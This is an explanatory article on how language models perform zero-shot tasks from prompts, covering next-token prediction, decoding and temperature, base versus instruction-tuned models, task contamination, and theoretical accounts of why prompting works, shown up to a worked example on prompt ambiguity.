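# Zero-shot task performance of language models, and how far prompting can be relied on

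## Next-token prediction, prompts and the meaning of "zero-shot"

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind today's chatbots are first trained only to predict what comes next in a document from the text so far. Nobody labels the documents that happen to contain a translation or a solved problem. Even so, a model with only this training will often translate a sentence or answer a factual question when given a prompt, which is text that sets up the task. The prompt doesn't change the model's internal settings. When the prompt includes no solved examples, researchers call the performance zero-shot.

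OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, demonstrated the effect on a range of tasks in 2019 with a model called GPT-2. Typing a request in ordinary words has since become the normal way to use AI, but it is less dependable than it looks. Rewording a question, or just asking it again, can change the answer, and some correct answers are copied from the training data. Judging how much this matters requires a rough idea of what the model computes.

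### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are autoregressive transformers. A transformer is a type of neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. An autoregressive model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

A token is a word or part of a word, and the splits don't always fall where a linguist would put them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 treated "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why models of that period had trouble with long sums. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

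To get the probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it requires no assumptions about language. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a text, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat". The probability that the text begins "The cat sat" is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001.

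Training adjusts the weights so that real text gets higher probabilities. At each position in a document, the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 1.61 for 0.2, and 4.61 for 0.01. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. For "The cat sat", the three penalties add up to 9.21, which is minus the logarithm of one in ten thousand, the probability the model gave to the whole phrase. Lowering the total penalty is therefore the same as raising the probability of the training text.

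Truth appears nowhere in this calculation. A false sentence in the training data pulls on the weights just as a true one does.

### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text placed before the point where the model starts to predict. Take the prompt "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". The last step inside the network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that only four tokens come out with any probability worth mentioning: "Canberra" with 60%, "Sydney" with 25%, "Melbourne" with 10% and "The" with 5%. (These figures are invented.)

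A decoding method then chooses a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "Canberra", every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

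| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 83% | 60% | 43% |
| Sydney | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| The | 1% | 5% | 12% |

As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At T = 1, a user who asks the question four times should expect "Sydney" about once, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. "The" is not an error here, since "The capital is Canberra" may well follow.

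For many tasks, the tester must also convert the model's output into an answer that can be marked. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, describe labelling a film review as positive or negative. The tester puts the review into a template with a blank, which gives text such as "I love this movie. Overall, it was a … movie". The tester then finds the word from a permitted list that makes the filled-in text most probable, and maps that word (such as "excellent" or "horrible") to a label. The scoring rule is the procedure that turns probabilities or generated text into an answer that can be marked, and two testers who use different scoring rules can get different results from the same model.

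A high-probability answer can also be wrong. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced GPT-2, lists the model's most confident answers to a set of trivia questions. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 incorrectly answered "California", with a probability of 59.2%.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Everything so far describes a base model, which is a language model trained to predict the next token of text but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions or reason. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers misjudge such models by treating their output as an attempt at the right answer. A base model produces a likely continuation of its prompt. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model given a multiple-choice question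 might continue with "C. The answer is incorrect because…", which is what its training rewarded. This example shows that a likely continuation can be a wrong answer, but not how often that happens. In most text that sets out a question and then an answer, the answer is presumably meant to be right.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions and good responses, usually also with feedback. Training still begins with next-token prediction but, as Chan and colleagues explain, the data differ. Developers put each pair in a template with special markers showing where the instruction ends and the response begins, and they typically compute the training loss only on the response. Because a good response always follows the marker in this data, it becomes the likely continuation. Developers then often train the model on pairs of responses, one preferred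 and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which introduces an open multilingual model, states that base models "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". That is too strong, since GPT-2 answered some questions without any instruction tuning, but it fairly describes how a base model seems to someone trying to chat with it.

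The distinction between the two kinds of model has also become less clear. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between the bulk training on web text and the fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text in instruction format. For the leading coding models, the stage runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Chan and colleagues count midtraining as part of pretraining, so a model that has been through it is still "base" by their definition. Web text has changed too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, since this cannot be ruled out. The training data for a 2026 base model may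 therefore include a good deal of instruction-following, far more than GPT-2's did.

### Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot, fine-tuned

The standard terms for how much help a model gets with a task come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its running example is translation from English to French.

- In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and the weights change.
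- In few-shot use the weights stay fixed. The prompt contains some solved examples, English words with their French equivalents, and then a new English word. Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once.
- One-shot use is the same with a single solved example.
- In zero-shot use the prompt has only the instruction, "Translate English to French", and the word to translate.

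Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot testing can be "unfairly hard". Even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include, and one example would show them. A poor zero-shot score can therefore mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the prompt did not make clear what the tester wanted.

### Two senses of "zero-shot"

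The term "zero-shot" is older than prompting and used to mean something else. *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used it for a classifier that has to predict categories missing from its training set. A program trained on pictures of horses, for example, might identify its first zebra from the description "a striped horse". *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) found that most work on text used a definition under which only some of the labels are new, and proposed a stricter one under which there is no labelled data for the task at all. Both definitions depend on what is missing from the training data.

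Radford and colleagues changed the meaning of "zero-shot". In their paper, a model performs a task zero-shot when it does so "without any parameter or architecture modification", which restricts how people use the model but not what its training text contained. The term now has two senses. In the test-time sense, a model performs a task with no weight updates for it and no solved examples in the prompt. In the novelty sense, the task did not appear in the model's training. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) uses the novelty sense, counting an evaluation as zero-shot only if the model "has seen zero examples for the task".

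A model can easily be zero-shot in the test-time sense but not in the novelty sense. Suppose its training text includes ten thousand lines of the form "English: cheese. French: fromage." If someone then types "English: butter. French:" and the model produces "beurre", the prompt contained no solved example and the model's weights did not change, but it had already seen many English-to-French translations in training. The reverse is also possible. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up puzzles, such as unscrambling words, with solved examples in the prompt. This is few-shot use, but they thought the model was probably learning such puzzles from scratch, whereas translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

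People often confuse the different senses of "zero-shot". *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) lists as one advantage of zero-shot use that "it also tests generalization to unseen tasks". This is true only if the tasks are unseen, which can't be determined from the prompt.

The test-time sense of "zero-shot" is better, mainly because people can check it by reading the prompt and confirming that nobody fine-tuned the model for the test. Checking novelty means searching the training data, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says there is almost never a guarantee that a benchmark is new to a large language model. Novelty matters a great deal, but it is a separate property. The lack of it is called task contamination, which means that the training data contains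 solved examples of the task, though not the test items themselves.

### Hard cases

Radford and colleagues reported GPT-2's translation test as zero-shot, although their prompt contained a series of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a final English sentence followed only by an equals sign. The label was correct by their own criterion, since the model's weights did not change, but the test was few-shot in the test-time sense defined above. Brown and colleagues, who included Radford and Wu, took much the same view the next year. In a footnote, they called "zero-shot transfer" ambiguous because a method that supplies demonstrations "is not truly learning from zero examples".

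GPT-2's translation wasn't zero-shot in the novelty sense either. Radford and colleagues had filtered out web pages in other languages, but about 10 megabytes of French got through, and the English pages contained occasional translations, such as one speaker's remark that the word "perfume" is "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" GPT-2's trivia answers weren't zero-shot either, because that prompt also opened with example questions and answers. Its summaries were zero-shot in the test-time sense, as the prompt was a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read".

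Its reading comprehension test is harder to classify. The questions were part of conversations about a document, and the prompt for each question included the conversation up to that point. The model needs the earlier exchange because a follow-up like "Why?" makes no sense without it, but the exchange also shows what a good answer looks like. A strict reader would call the test zero-shot for the first question and few-shot for the rest.

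Suppose a chat model is asked to translate a sentence, with no examples in the prompt, after its developers have trained it on thousands of similar instructions. Its weights don't change in use, but they did change for this task during that earlier training. Whether the model meets the condition "no weight updates for the task" therefore depends on when we start counting. It is performing zero-shot if we count from its release, but if we count from the end of pretraining, it is a fine-tuned model whose fine-tuning covered many tasks at once. Counting from release is sensible for describing what a user does, but it makes "zero-shot" a poor basis for comparing models, because one model may have been trained on a task that another was not. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on the same base model. For a well-known sentiment test, they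 found eight examples of the task in Alpaca's data and none in Vicuna's. For a test of whether one sentence implies another, they found none in Alpaca's and 33 in Vicuna's.

*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) offers terms for the difference. Under its definitions, "zero-shot generalization" is handling a task that training never included, and "zero-shot transfer" is training on a task or dataset and then applying the model to a related one with no more training. The chat model's translation is at best transfer. (The phrase is no safer than the word: the footnote in which Brown and colleagues called "zero-shot transfer" ambiguous was about its use for prompting in general, with or without examples.)

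Experimenters who control the fine-tuning can better ensure that a test task is unseen. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and tested each type on a model whose instruction tuning had left out the whole cluster. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, they also left out the paraphrase cluster because the two tasks were too similar. Leaving out whole clusters is a much stricter standard than holding back a single dataset, but it still makes a task "unseen" only relative to instruction tuning. The rule did not apply to the pretraining data, which included web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia articles.

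In the last case, a base model's training text included solved exercises of the kind it now faces. Suppose the prompt is a quadratic equation that appears nowhere in the training data, but the data include ten thousand other quadratics with their solutions. The model's answer is zero-shot in the test-time sense, even though the task is contaminated. How far the task is from being new to the model depends on what counts as the same task. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from training examples just like the test, through the same task in another format, to a skill learned entirely afresh. They suspect that GPT-3's position on this spectrum varied from task to task.

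A text search will not settle where a given model falls. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) checked for long strings that its test inputs shared with the pretraining corpus. This is a reasonable way to catch copied test items, but it would miss all ten thousand of the other quadratics. Searching for examples of the task is harder because the same exercise can appear in many formats, and Li and Flanigan warn that failing to find examples is not evidence that the corpus had none.

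## The argument that predicting text includes performing tasks

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, argues that a text predictor should be able to learn tasks such as translation and question answering. People often include examples of these tasks while writing about other things. A model can't predict such passages well without getting better at the tasks in them, so a model that keeps improving at prediction should eventually learn the tasks. The link between predicting these passages and performing the tasks is close to a mathematical truth, but the conclusion also assumes that web pages contain enough examples and that training in practice gets far enough to learn from them.

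### Tasks written as text

Radford and colleagues describe learning a single task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system that performs many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence could be given for translation or for correction.

Engineers had often built the task into the system, for instance by giving each task its own encoder. McCann and colleagues showed in 2018 that the task can be specified in words instead. They wrote a translation example as one sequence, with the words "translate to french" followed by the English text and then the French text. A reading comprehension example consisted of "answer the question", a document, a question and an answer. In this format, p(output | input, task) is the probability of some tokens given earlier ones, which a language model already computes.

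The training objectives also line up. Supervised training on such a sequence penalises the model only for its predictions of the output tokens, while language-model training penalises it for every token, outputs included. Radford and colleagues concluded that a global minimum of the language-model objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one. The reason is that the total penalty is a sum over positions, and at each position the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of what comes next. A model that is right at every position is right at the output positions. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) states the same fact position by position: when the total expected loss is at its minimum, so is the loss at each point in the text. (The converse fails. A model could predict the French perfectly and be hopeless at predicting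 the English before it.)

Radford and colleagues' remaining premise is that the web already contains sequences that demonstrate tasks, so nobody has to write them specially. Their training set, WebText, held about 8 million documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. One article in it quotes a politician's post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and adds that this "translates as" the English "Lie lie and something will always remain." Another writer says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and puts "I'm not a fool" in brackets. Radford and colleagues call such passages "naturally occurring demonstrations". In the first example, the words "translates as" serve as an instruction, although their author was only helping readers who don't know French.

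From this, Radford and colleagues speculated (their word) that a large enough model will begin to infer and perform these tasks, because doing so improves its predictions.

### Short of the minimum

The claim about minima is correct, but it describes a model that has reached the minimum, and nobody has trained one. In preliminary experiments on sequences in McCann's format, Radford and colleagues found that large language models learned several tasks at once, though much more slowly than models with direct supervision. On real web text, GPT-2 was not close to converging, and its predictions of held-out pages were still improving when training stopped.

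When a model's loss is above the minimum, a low average doesn't show where the remaining errors are. Take a 1,000-token article that translates a single word, "cheese", as "fromage". Raising the probability of "fromage" from 0.01 to 0.9 cuts the loss on that token from 4.61 to 0.11, but lowers the article's average loss by only 0.0045. A model that can't translate at all, but whose loss is 0.005 lower on each of the other 999 tokens, has a lower average loss than the model that can. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in all the documents, whereas success at a task depends on the loss on the answer given the prompt. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that even models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can differ in how well they do on later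 tasks.

How strongly training pushes a model to learn a task depends on how much of the text demonstrates it. A task that appears once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to teach it.

### How many demonstrations there are

Researchers have checked this most carefully for translation, since a program can detect two languages on one page. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found over 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering all 44 languages they looked for alongside English. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair. Most passages that mix languages contain no translation. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, 20 did, and many of the others just cited a foreign title or had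 unrelated text in the two languages.

Counting demonstrations doesn't prove that the model learned from them. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch with and without the mixed-language documents, which made up about 2% of the corpus. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

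| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Translated documents put back | 20.2 |
| Documents that mix languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Shao and colleagues restored nearly all the lost ability by putting back only the translated documents, about a seventh of what they had removed. This strongly supports the premise about demonstrations, at least for small models. The prompts contained five solved examples, so these are few-shot results. The ability may last only if training keeps including translated text. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), models that saw all their translated text at the start of training could translate for a while, then lost the ability completely after that text ran out.

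Larger models seem to need demonstrations less. When Briakou and colleagues removed the passages containing translations, a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU at zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. A model with 8 billion fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Even after they filtered out nearly everything that wasn't English, the larger model still scored 17.3. This is partly explained by the foreign text that slipped through the filter and by the alphabet and many words these languages share with English, but the score is still higher than we would expect if the model learned to translate only from demonstrations. Shao and colleagues found something similar for questions in one language about a passage in another. Removing the mixed-language documents made no consistent difference on one test and lowered the score on another by about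 a tenth.

Thin coverage in the training data may be a more serious obstacle for tasks that need several steps of working. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple linear model trained on a mixture of problems with and without their worked steps. When worked steps are rare, the model fails to generalise from next-token training, even though it can learn from the worked examples.

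### Prompts that no one would write, and answers that people would

Even if the training data covers a task well, the tester's prompt may look like nothing in that data. The argument about minima does not apply to such a prompt, because the training loss only measures the model's predictions after text that occurs in the data. The model's behaviour after any other text depends on how it generalises.

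Briakou and colleagues found an example of this in PaLM. Some translated passages in its training data label the languages with codes such as "FR:", but the researchers found no such labels for the less common languages. When they used the codes as zero-shot prompts for translating from English into those languages, the translations scored 2.7 on a 100-point scale of character overlap, and only 3.4% of the output was in the right language. When the prompts gave the language names in English, the translations scored 28.3, so the model had translation ability that the coded prompts failed to elicit.

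A likely continuation can be a wrong answer. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were valid continuations that couldn't be the last word. Nothing in the prompt had indicated that the sentence was about to end. Blocking very common words such as "the", which rarely end a sentence, raised accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2% without any change to the model.

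More training won't fix every case like this, since a perfect predictor of people's writing would reproduce their common mistakes.

### Natural tasks

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) turns part of the argument into a theorem. It covers only text classification, and its running example is labelling film reviews, as in Liu and colleagues' template.

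One way to classify a movie review as positive or negative is to compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" as the next token, though the next token is much more likely to be something like "The", which starts a new sentence and doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the movie. Saunshi and colleagues suggest appending "This movie is" to the review, which makes words like "good" and "boring" likely. One can then give each word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and add up the words' probabilities multiplied by their weights. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

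A task is natural, in their terms, if a weighted sum of the *true* next-word probabilities can classify its texts with low loss. The true probabilities are the frequencies in the text that the model is learning to predict. If p\*(w | s) is the true probability of word w after text s, and v(w) is the word's weight, the score of s is the sum of v(w) × p\*(w | s) over all words. With labels y of +1 and −1, the hinge loss on a text is 1 − y × score, or zero if that is negative. A task is (τ, B)-natural if some weights, none larger than B in size, give an average loss of at most τ.

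Saunshi and colleagues show informally that τ is at most four times the error rate of the best possible classifier, so τ is small when the task is unambiguous. B is roughly one divided by the total probability of the telling words. If those words are rare, their weights must be large to produce a decent score, and large weights magnify any mistake in the probabilities.

The theorem concerns a model whose cross-entropy loss is within ε of the lowest achievable. On a (τ, B)-natural task, a linear classifier that uses the model's probabilities can achieve a loss of at most

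τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

γ measures how common the task's texts are in the training distribution. It equals 1 if the task and training distributions are the same, and about 0.001 if the task's texts make up a thousandth of the corpus. The extra loss from using a model instead of the true probabilities shrinks with the square root of ε, so the model has to come four times closer to optimal to halve that loss.

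### An example with four words

Suppose the task consists of two equally common reviews, each followed by "This movie is". All the figures are invented.

| Next word | Weight | Positive review: true | Positive review: model | Negative review: true | Negative review: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +5 | 10% | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| great | +5 | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| boring | −5 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 8% |
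| terrible | −5 | 1% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| all others | 0 | 80% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| **Score** | | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| **Hinge loss** | | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The telling words have a total probability of 20%, which gives B = 1/0.2 = 5. With the true probabilities, the average loss is 0.3, so the task is (0.3, 5)-natural. The model's predictions are less confident and its average loss is 0.55, but it gets both signs right.

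If the model spreads the remaining 81% over the other words in the right proportions, its excess cross-entropy ε is about 0.0092. With γ = 1, the theorem's bound is 0.3 + √(2 × 25 × 0.0092), or about 0.98. The true loss of 0.55 is well below that. But a classifier that gives every review a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1, so the bound guarantees only slightly better performance than that classifier.

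The proof shows where the slack comes from. The hinge loss changes by no more than the score does. For the positive review, the score moved by 0.25. Since no weight exceeds 5, the score can't move by more than 5 times the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits the total difference to √(2 × excess cross-entropy). Here that limit is 0.14, while the actual difference was 0.06, so using it raises the limit on the score's movement from 0.30 to 0.70.

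The bound is far worse for a realistic γ. If film reviews are a thousandth of the corpus, the second term grows from 0.68 to about 21, because the theorem has to cover the case where all the model's errors fall on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version with a smaller coefficient, which stays near 1 when the model's errors don't depend on the kind of text. That condition is plausible, but it can't be verified from the loss.

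The formula also gives one reason why prompts help. Without "This movie is", the telling words might have a total probability of 1%. B would then be 100, and the second term would be twenty times as large. But a review followed by "This movie is" is less natural text than the review alone, so the prompt may lower γ as it improves B. A good prompt therefore makes the telling words likely while still reading like something a person might have written.

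### The experiments on SST and AG News

Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They kept the model fixed and trained linear classifiers on different parts of its output. The SST dataset consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The AG News dataset consists of articles in four categories, for which the prompt was "This article is about". The figures are percentages of correct answers.

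| What the classifier used | SST | SST with prompt | AG News | AG News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two telling tokens per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Up to 30 telling tokens | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| 768 random mixtures of all token probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| 768 conditional mean features | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| 768 internal features | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
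| None (fine-tuned the whole model) | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The 30-token result is the most direct evidence for the completion idea. The probabilities of a few obvious words, such as "boring" and "fantastic" for films, were enough to classify most sentences. Random mixtures of all the probabilities did much worse, so the choice of words mattered.

AG News is a weaker test than SST because a classifier that only counts short sequences of words scores 92.4% on it, more than anything in the table except fine-tuning. Such a classifier scores 80.9% on SST.

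The internal features, the numbers from which GPT-2 computes its logits, outperform the probabilities in every test. The theorem doesn't fully explain this. For models of GPT-2's design, Saunshi and colleagues prove the same bound for what they call conditional mean features, which are averages of the word vectors weighted by each word's predicted probability. The bound would also apply to the internal features if they were a linear function of these averages, but in GPT-2 this is only roughly true.

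They also tested for the square-root relationship. They trained a model from scratch on film and product reviews, saved copies during training, and plotted each copy's loss on SST against its cross-entropy. A square-root curve fitted reasonably well. But they chose three constants to make it fit, and the theorem gives only an upper limit, so many other curves would have been compatible with the theorem.

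### From features to prompting

Every classifier in these experiments learned its weights from labelled examples, 6,920 of them for SST, so even the version with only ":)" and ":(" was not zero-shot. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but the experimenters used labels to find them. It therefore does more to explain why the model's outputs are useful inputs for a classifier than why someone can type a request and get an answer.

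The gap is narrower than it first appears, because the steps of the proof hold for any fixed weights up to size B, including weights picked by hand, as in the example above. If those weights would work well with the true probabilities, they'll work nearly as well with a sufficiently good model. But checking whether they would work well with the true probabilities requires labels.

The theorem's restriction to classification is a bigger limitation. It doesn't cover translation, which has no short list of telling words and was the example Radford and colleagues relied on most.

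The theorem also assumes that a weighted sum of next-word probabilities can recover the label, which may be what most needs explaining. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derive this from a model of how text is generated, in which a hidden state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely, and the label depends on the hidden state. Under certain conditions, a linear classifier then recovers the label exactly. The simplest version requires at least as many words as hidden states, which they consider unrealistic, so they relax this requirement by adding a trained prompt. Both the classifier and the prompt still need labelled data, and the language models they study fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

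More recent theory deals more directly with generated answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy is a poor guide to success when a system samples several answers and keeps the best. Success then depends on whether the model gives good answers enough probability to turn up among the samples, which can happen even when its cross-entropy is far from optimal. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, treats classification and generation in one framework. For classification, Wang splits the excess error into a part due to imperfect pretraining and a part due to limited labels. For generation, Wang proves that an accurate predictor must put most of its probability on plausible next tokens. These can include wrong answers, such as "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital, if people write them there often enough.

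## How a prompt tells the model which task to perform

A prompt often has several good continuations. "Albert Einstein was" could lead to "German", "a physicist" or "wise", depending on whether the writer is giving people's nationalities, professions or characters. Researchers call this unstated purpose the latent task. The right probabilities for the next word depend on it, so a model needs to pick up clues about it from the preceding words to predict text well. According to the latent-task account of prompting, a prompt works by supplying such clues.

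### Documents with a hidden purpose

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each document begins with a random choice of concept, the paper's term for a latent task, and that concept governs the whole document. One concept might be the short biography, which usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The training data doesn't label the concepts, so a language model has to infer them from the text.

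The ideal prediction is then a weighted average over the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The weights p(concept | prompt) are called the posterior. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to how common the concept is (its prior) times how probable the concept makes the prompt. If concept A is twice as common as concept B, but B makes the prompt six times as probable as A does, then B is three times as probable as A given the prompt.

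The formula describes what a network predicts, not how it computes those predictions. If the predictions are exactly right, they will match the formula even if nothing inside the network resembles a list of concepts and their probabilities.

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain few-shot prompts, which don't look like ordinary documents. Their example is "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". A biography would follow "German" with an occupation, but this prompt jumps to another person. Such jumps are improbable under every concept and could cause errors in inferring the concept.

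The theorem assumes that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token from each. It also assumes that the language model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept appears in the training data. Under these assumptions, if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the jumps can provide against it, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

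As a rough illustration, suppose each example triples the odds of the right concept against its closest rival, and each jump at worst halves them. Each example then multiplies the odds by at least 1.5, and ten examples multiply them by at least 57. If a jump could cut the odds to a quarter, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump.

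Real prompts have a handful of examples, not infinitely many. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a version of the result for a finite number of examples. The proof allows for imperfect pretraining and doesn't assume hidden Markov models, but it still requires that every task have some minimum share of the training data and that the tasks be distinguishable. The paper concludes that in this setting the examples mainly identify a task the model has already learned, and do little to teach the task.

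### An artificial language with five concepts

Nobody can list the latent tasks in real web text, so Xie and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial dataset called GINC. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. They trained small models on the documents and tested the models with prompts of up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect model would score 100%.

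Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. These are the results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50 tokens:

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, beat every transformer, perhaps because its design is closer to a hidden Markov model. Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer outscored the 12-layer one even though both had the same loss. But the difference is within the margin of error, and it disappeared with a vocabulary of 150.

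Adding examples to the prompt didn't help when all the training documents came from one concept, or when they were random sequences that included every possible transition between tokens. In this setting, at least, the models needed training data with several distinct concepts to learn to tell them apart. They also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from the training data.

Zero-shot prompts sometimes work better than few-shot ones. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they added a few examples and could recover when they added more. They suggest that the jumps between examples lower accuracy at first, until the evidence in the examples outweighs this effect. GPT-3 also did better zero-shot than with one or a few examples on some tests, including LAMBADA.

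### Pretraining error plus ambiguity

Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit of many examples, so it doesn't cover zero-shot prompts. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, prove a bound that does. Let x be the prompt, y a possible response and θₓ the most probable latent task given x. They define the prompt's task ambiguity as

A(x) = 1 − p(θₓ | x)

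Their Theorem 12 compares the probability the trained model gives to y with the true probability of y when the latent task is θₓ. The gap between them is at most the pretraining error plus A(x). The pretraining error is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies in the kind of text it was trained on.

The ambiguity part takes only a few lines to derive. Across all the documents that could begin with x, the true probability of y is an average over the latent tasks:

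p(y | x) = Σ p(θ | x) × p(y | x, θ)

Subtracting p(y | x, θₓ) from both sides cancels the contribution of the likeliest task and leaves a sum over the others:

p(y | x) − p(y | x, θₓ) = Σ p(θ | x) × [p(y | x, θ) − p(y | x, θₓ)], for θ ≠ θₓ

Each bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weights in front of the brackets add up to A(x), so the sum is at most A(x) in absolute value.

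"Albert Einstein was" is Jiao and colleagues' own example of an ambiguous prompt. With some invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

| Latent task | Probability given the prompt | Probability of "a physicist" | Probability of "German" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Nationality | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Character | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.52** | **0.29** |

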